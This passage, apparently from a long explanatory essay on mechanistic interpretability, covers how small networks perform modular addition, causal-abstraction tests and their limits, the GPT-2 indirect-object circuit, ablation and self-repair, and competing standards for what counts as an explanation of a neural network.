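He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, thought that earlier work had not fully explained how individual neurons combine to produce the answer. They studied networks without attention, mostly adding modulo 23, and based their mathematical account on neurons that square their input. Such a neuron receives

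cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is a shift that varies from neuron to neuron. The last factor contains half the angle of the sum, like the halfway point on the pizza. Squaring doubles the angle, because cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, and so produces a wave in a + b with a shift of 2φ. In the trained networks, the neurons' output weights did have almost exactly double the shift of their input weights.

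Each neuron also contributes unwanted terms that depend on its shift, φ. The shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

The factor containing a − b doesn't cancel. If the network uses all the waves equally, this factor gives the answers 2a and 2b half the score of the correct answer. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the highest-scoring wrong answers should therefore be 20 and 6. Someone who knew only that the network adds correctly would have no reason to expect this.

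*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that adds images, rather than numbers given as symbols, also turns its inputs into waves and uses trigonometric identities to combine them.

### Matching interventions

The dispute over clocks and pizzas raises the question of what it means for a network to use a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend an answer based on causal abstraction. An algorithm describes a network if we can translate the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions have matching results:

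translation of (network after intervention) = algorithm after translated intervention

We can change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or we can translate the change first and make it in the algorithm. Both methods should give the same result. This is close to Woodward's view of explanation, because we must be able to use the algorithm to answer what-if questions about the network as well as to reproduce its ordinary answers.

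A common test, called activation patching, is to run the network on one input and replace some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. Suppose a small network adds modulo 12 with the slow and fast waves. We run it on 10 + 3, but replace the coordinates of the 10 with those of the 2 from a run on 2 + 7. The algorithm predicts that the network will output 5, the sum of 2 and 3.

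That test might not tell us much, since many ways of adding would give 5. But suppose we replace only the 10's coordinates on the slow circle. The slow wave now peaks at 5 and the fast one still peaks at 1, so 5 and 1 each total only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The answer 6 has the highest total, 1.73, because it gets 0.87 from each wave. It is one slow step, or 30 degrees, from the slow wave's peak. It is five fast steps from the fast wave's peak, which come to 750 degrees, or two full turns plus 30.

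The algorithm therefore predicts that the network will output 6, which isn't the correct answer to 10 + 3, 2 + 7 or 2 + 3. If the network outputs 6, that is much better evidence for the two waves than any number of correct sums. Researchers make many such replacements and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

### Many explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search nearly all possible explanations.

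The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 and, on average, could interpret the neurons in each as logic gates in about 536 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the replacement test worked perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

The candidates could differ in the way that these two do:

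- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

These algorithms always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. Two explanations that attribute different algorithms to the network therefore disagree, even if both pass every test.

Larger networks had more interpretations. The median number was 38 with two neurons per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

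Some of these explanations may be more compatible than they look. A network might contain several parts that can each do the task alone, so finding 85 such parts doesn't show that there are 85 conflicting explanations of the whole network. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, which leaves few ways for an explanation to fail. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest networks.

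### A translation that does all the work

Causal abstraction has another weakness if we may translate between the network and the algorithm however we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that does the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal values in every layer, and that setting the values in any layer appropriately can produce any output.

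For example, suppose a network has memorised all 144 sums modulo 12. Each sum produces a different pattern of internal values, so we can write a dictionary that lists what each pattern means. For the pattern that 10 + 3 produces, the dictionary gives the first number's angle as 300 degrees and the second's as 90. To replace the first angle with that of 2, we insert the pattern listed in the dictionary. The network then answers 5 and passes the test, but only because whoever wrote the dictionary had already done the sum.

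Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem also arises in practice. They tested language models with random parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the task is to name the recipient. With a sufficiently complicated translation, the models matched an algorithm for the task almost perfectly, even though they could not do the task.

### Proposed remedies

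One remedy is to allow only simple translations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear translations, which can only rotate or reflect the space of internal values, came close to a perfect match only in trained models. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Another possible remedy is to weigh how complicated a translation has to be against how well it works, but nobody has a principled way to set the balance.

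It may be better to test the translation on cases that weren't used to construct it. When Sutter and colleagues tested theirs on sentences with new names, it failed. A dictionary of 144 sums would likewise be no help for a 13-hour clock. Geiger and colleagues also think the question of which translations to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

These remedies do less to address the many explanations found by Méloux and colleagues, who suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or testing it in several ways. They also consider accepting many explanations, as long as each helps to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it means giving up the claim to know which algorithm the network uses.

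Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they are measuring, which interventions their claim covers, and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. For the exclusive-or network, researchers would then report a set of explanations that pass the tests instead of choosing one. This would keep readers from mistaking one explanation for the only one, though it wouldn't reduce the number of explanations.

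In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying how either works. Their method makes many versions of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compares the internal values of all the versions. They tested it on 600 networks built to use six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. It clearly separated the networks that sort the list from those that count repeated numbers. But researchers must still identify the parts that don't affect behaviour, and knowing that two networks work alike doesn't explain how either works.

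### Proving that a network works

A stricter standard is that an explanation should let us prove how accurate the network is in less time than it would take to run it on every input. For addition modulo 113 there are 12,769 inputs, which a computer can check in moments.

The five waves give each answer a score that depends only on its distance from the correct one, so we don't need to check every sum separately. Answers that are too high or too low by the same amount get the same score, which leaves only 56 distances to check. If the five waves count equally, the correct answer always scores 5, and the highest score for any wrong answer is about 2.59, when it is 16 too high or too low. So 56 short calculations prove that the algorithm gets all 12,769 sums right.

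To prove the same about the actual network, we also have to show that its scores stay close enough to the algorithm's. On the same scale, the network will always answer correctly if every score is within 1.2 of the algorithm's, because the algorithm's correct answer leads by 2.41. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. That figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out much larger errors on a few addition problems.

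Jason Gross and colleagues tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations let them prove a higher minimum. But small errors with no obvious pattern added up through the network and weakened the guarantees.

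An explanation could instead give an estimate. McCracken and colleagues proved a theorem about networks whose waves are chosen at random. For 113 numbers and five waves, it gives at least an 87 per cent chance that the correct answer leads every other by more than 0.5. Using the theorem doesn't require checking individual sums or distances, but it is less informative than the 56 calculations about the particular five waves in Nanda and colleagues' network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of neural networks to consist mostly of accurate predictions about average cases, not guarantees about the worst ones.

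Requiring a short proof would exclude the dictionary of memorised sums, since a proof based on it would have to go through the sums one by one. This requirement would not help much with the exclusive-or network, because running it on all four inputs is already quick.

A proof of accuracy also covers only the undisturbed network, so it doesn't predict the effects of perturbations. But a proof that follows the mechanism can often be adapted to a perturbed network. If we remove the wave with steps of 52 parts in 113, we can repeat the 56 calculations with the other four waves. The correct answer then scores 4 and the closest wrong one about 3.24, so the algorithm still gets every sum right, but its smallest lead falls from 2.41 to 0.76. Running the undamaged network on all 12,769 sums would prove its accuracy just as well, but wouldn't show what happens without that wave.

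## A circuit in GPT-2 and claims to understand language models

Language models do far more than add, and nobody can list the correct output for every possible text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain these models, usually choose a narrow task and look for the parts of the model that perform it. The most studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

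They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which, at about 124 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Researchers still use the task to try out new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the model's answer can be checked from a single word. The explanation is now mainly of historical interest because later tests revealed what it had left out.

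### How GPT-2 chooses the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At each word, a head computes a pattern called a query and compares it with patterns called keys, computed from that word and all the earlier ones. The better a word's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that word, which researchers call attending to it. The head then takes some information from the words it attends to and adds it to the current word's running total, which later layers use. After the last layer, the model turns the last word's running total into a score for every word that could come next.

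Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name scored an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one. The scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 does this by finding the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains. They attributed these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

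- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- Previous-token heads act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record that "John" came just before it.
- Induction heads act at the second "John" and use that record to find "went". This is another way to detect that "John" is a repeat.
- Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") act at the last word, "to". They use what the earlier heads recorded at the second "John" to make the name movers attend less to "John".
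- Three name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.
- Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Eight backup name-mover heads take over the copying if somebody disables the name movers.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer with a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent to one destination with what it sent when the model read a sentence with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so if the head was helping to choose between Mary and John, the correct name's lead should shrink.

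Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the output. They identified the name movers as heads where this greatly reduced the lead, and the negative name movers as heads where it increased the lead. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They worked back to the names in the same way.

They also checked that name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

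### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these heads were the whole mechanism by disabling some heads and leaving others alone. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later parts of the model that rely on its usual level, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences with three different names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

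They called a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the correct name's average lead was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the whole model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still lead us to mispredict how a model responds to perturbations. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task and succeeds if either works. Each alone is perfectly faithful, but someone who knows about only one will wrongly predict that the model fails without it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to respond in the same way no matter which of the circuit's heads we disable.

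There are more than 67 million ways to choose some of the 26 heads, so the researchers could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they disabled heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for sets of heads that maximised the difference between the circuit and the model, they found sets for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead. For those sets, the circuit was almost useless for predicting what the model would do.

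Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. Wang and colleagues tested each head by looking for a set of other heads to disable first, so that removing the head itself would then change the lead. They always found a set for which the change was at least 1 per cent of the lead's original value, so no head is irrelevant, though some contribute very little.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three of the heads that detect repeats. It came within 0.1 of the model's lead, closer than the full circuit did, but was much worse at predicting the effect of disabling random heads. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have had no reason to include the other 13 heads.

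Neither circuit explains the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues found that the model couldn't do the task at all without the neuron layers after the first one, but left the role of these layers for others to study.

### When Mary appears twice

If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made fewer mistakes than with the original sentences. The predictions succeeded, though Wang and colleagues conceded that somebody could have thought of such sentences without knowing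 the circuit.

The three steps imply that if both names appear twice, the model should discard both and have no name left. Yet it still usually chooses correctly. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the circuit and the model on such sentences.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's lead for "Mary" | Circuit's lead for "Mary" | Circuit's lead as a share of the model's |
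|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the full model on sentences that the circuit should not have been able to handle. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route to the heads that detect repeats, because other routes mattered little in the original sentences. Ablating those other routes stops the heads from detecting that "Mary" is also a repeat. The circuit therefore always rejects "John", which happens to be right, but the intact model doesn't work that way.

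They then searched for circuits for the new sentences. Both circuits they found used all the heads from the original one, with some extra connections from the added words. The list of heads had therefore held up better than the account of how they work together.

### Other ways to disable a head

The score of 87 per cent also depends on the kind of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied three choices that Wang and colleagues had made. The first is whether to replace a head's entire output or only what it sends along particular connections. The second is whether to replace it with an average or with the value from one other sentence. The third is whether to ablate the circuit's heads at the words where they supposedly do nothing, or to leave those heads intact at every word.

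Depending on these choices, the circuit's score ranged from below 0 per cent, where it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, to above 100 per cent. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a typical score well above 100 per cent.

Even the method of averaging affects the circuit's score. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 in the model on one sentence and by 1 on another, while in the circuit it leads by 3 and 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the average lead. But it recovers 75 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, which average to 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave much higher scores, and that the circuit matched the model poorly on many individual sentences.

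They argued that the choice of ablation partly determines what we are explaining. If we set outputs to zero, we remove the information that a name should come next, so a complete circuit has to include whatever supplies it. If we replace outputs with their averages, we keep that information and only have to explain how the model chooses between names.

Miller and colleagues supported this with tiny networks that other researchers had compiled from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss some of the correct connections in these networks. But those connections mattered only under zero ablation, and the methods were based on replacing values with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues counted only the connections that matter under such replacement, all three methods identified them perfectly.

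### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 per cent because other heads made up for their loss, which researchers call self-repair. Someone who had run only this experiment might have concluded that the name movers do almost nothing.

The negative name movers account for some of this self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what one of these heads does in ordinary text. If earlier layers strongly predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" a more likely prediction. In the original task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and the negative heads partly reverse the increase. Without the name movers, "Mary" is predicted less strongly, so the negative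 heads lower its score by less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair to this effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of language models processing ordinary text. They measured it as the amount a head adds directly to the correct word's score minus the amount the score falls when they ablate the head. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it was more than the head had added, so ablating a useful head improved the model's prediction.

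Some self-repair happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division makes everything else count for slightly more. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda tentatively estimated that this effect could make up for around 30 per cent of what a head adds.

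So a part may have a role even if ablating it has no effect. We can learn more by also disabling its possible replacements, or by holding later parts at their original values while we remove it. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring how much each part contributes. The repair is usually incomplete, so ablating most of the important heads still has a noticeable effect, but researchers could misclassify borderline heads.

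Self-repair is more like the compensation in the mouse's premotor cortex than the finch's slow recovery. Ablation doesn't change a model's parameters, so every later head applies the same rule to a different input. Someone who knew all the rules could predict the repair. Self-repair therefore shows that an account of the name movers alone leaves out parts we need to predict it, not that the heads lack the modularity Woodward required.

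### Three kinds of evidence

Joshi and colleagues proposed matching claims about language models to three kinds of evidence, which they took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example was a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Associational: activity in a layer predicts whether the model refuses | Researchers can detect refusal from that layer | The model computes refusal there |
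| Interventional: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or the change will work on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual: for one request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The same change will work for other requests |

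They warned in particular that a successful patch does not show that the patched parts are necessary. Copying the name movers' output into another run might be enough to make the model output "Mary", but because of the backup heads, the model can also do so without the name movers. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That estimate depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

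Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain. In one respect they are easier for a neural network than for a plant in a garden, because we can run the network again on the same input and change one thing. But we still have to decide what else to hold fixed. If we remove the head that adds 0.5, the score falls by 0.5 if we hold everything later at its original value, but by only 0.2 if we let later parts respond. Both figures are correct, so a claim about what would have happened "without the head" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether later parts were held fixed or allowed to respond.

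### From making a difference to having a role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described a different gap in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. An ablation can show that changing a part changes the behaviour without showing what the part does. They cited self-repair and the finch experiments as examples, since in both the result of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system responds.

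Hu and colleagues recommended establishing a part's causal role by stating what operation it performs and deriving predictions that other accounts wouldn't make. The predictions should specify which later values will change, when and how, and which will stay roughly the same.

Wang and colleagues had already done something similar with the heads that detect repeats. These heads might pass later heads either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Ablating them would spoil the answer in either case, so Wang and colleagues instead replaced their output with values from sentences that indicated a different position. This reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88 per cent of the fall they saw when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the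 repeated name first appeared rather than the name itself.

Hu and colleagues treat how these roles are organised as a further question. The distinction matters for the sentences with two Marys, where most heads in the circuit did much the same jobs as before, but the original list of connections no longer correctly described what information reached them.

### Estimating the results of untried interventions

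Nobody can test a circuit on all 67 million sets of heads, but researchers can use a random sample to estimate how well an explanation would do on average. In the method from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), they first declare which inputs and interventions their claim covers and how likely they are to draw each one. They then draw some at random, compare the explanation's predictions with what the network does, and score each comparison from 0 to 1. The average score estimates how well the explanation would do over the whole declared set, including the interventions they never tried.

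If they decide the number of trials in advance, a standard formula gives a number that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the true average lies outside it. For a margin of 0.05 and a chance of 5 per cent, n is ln(40)/0.005, or about 738. Researchers often check the results as they arrive, however, and might stop when the score happens to look good. Asiaee therefore calculated margins that stay valid however often they check, and used a technique that narrows these margins when the scores vary little.

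Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions that kept half of the 512 units in one layer. Each intervention replaced some of the units' values with values from another image. The best simplified version gave the same answer as the full network 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. The method's score is therefore reliable for new interventions from the declared set, but not for stronger ones or other kinds.

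Asiaee copied values from a circuit's heads in GPT-2 into a run on an altered sentence and measured how much of the correct name's lead returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97 per cent of the lead, but the three name movers alone recovered 96 per cent. We should expect this if the name movers carry the finished answer, since copying an answer restores it whether or not anyone knows how the model computed it. Asiaee acknowledged that the method makes a score reliable but does not guarantee that the score measures the right thing.

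### Rival standards

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation must describe the network itself, rather than a larger product built around it, and must refer to things that really exist inside the network. It must trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and its intermediate steps must match the network's, as must its final answers. It must also be falsifiable.

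The GPT-2 circuit falls short of this because it leaves out the neuron layers. On the sentences with two Marys, the circuit and the model often both chose "Mary" but reached the answer differently, which also shows that matching answers isn't enough. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition compares the steps only on a chosen range of inputs. They want the causal structure to match too, which would have to include what happens under interventions, but this isn't in the definition. They also think each network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the many explanations that passed every test on the exclusive-or network.

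Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues think the same applies to heads, neurons and larger groupings. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is sensible, but it doesn't make every explanation acceptable, because two accounts of the same heads that predict different results for the same ablation can't both be right.

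In 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, and others argued for a more practical standard. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by success on those tasks rather than by how fully the methods explain the model. This avoids spending years on an explanation nobody can use. Joshi and colleagues replied that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the real one, and that we need to know something about the causes to judge whether it will. They cited cases where methods for detecting concepts inside models had failed on new kinds of text.

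The field hasn't settled on either pragmatic research or the search for complete understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both among six current orientations.

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* rejects the demand for mechanisms altogether. Doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works, and employers trust people with dangerous jobs without scanning their brains. The paper proposes scoring every method by its predictions under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions, the hardest of which involve a different model. A method that reads a model's internal activity would get no credit for doing so unless it predicted better than one that only observes the model's behaviour.

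In a small trial on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, predictions based on the model's internal activity were no better than chance under unfamiliar conditions, while predictions based on its behaviour remained good. Looking inside a model therefore does not always help. But the trial tested a linear probe, a simple formula that finds patterns associated with an outcome, so we can conclude little from its failure about explanations based on interventions.

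Testing under new conditions also makes it harder to succeed from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the GPT-2 circuit's heads and their roles, but credited the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An AI that seems to rediscover this circuit may only be remembering it, as Leo remembered which keys open which locks. New conditions would reveal that Leo relies on a memorised list, but they would not distinguish Maya, who knows how the lock works, from Nina, whose app always gives the right answer.

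*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding* also reports an experiment on Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Many language models do better on difficult problems if they write out their reasoning before answering. Limiting the length of this reasoning made the models worse at problems that require combining several steps, but not at recognising patterns. The paper compares this with the way people find complex reasoning harder when they have to keep other things in mind.

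Limiting the reasoning is an intervention, and similar results in four model families make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to one model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the length of the written reasoning affects these models' performance on problems with several steps. It doesn't show whether the writing stores intermediate results for later use or just gives the model more computation before it answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length should do as much harm as removing it if storage matters, but little harm if the extra computation is enough.
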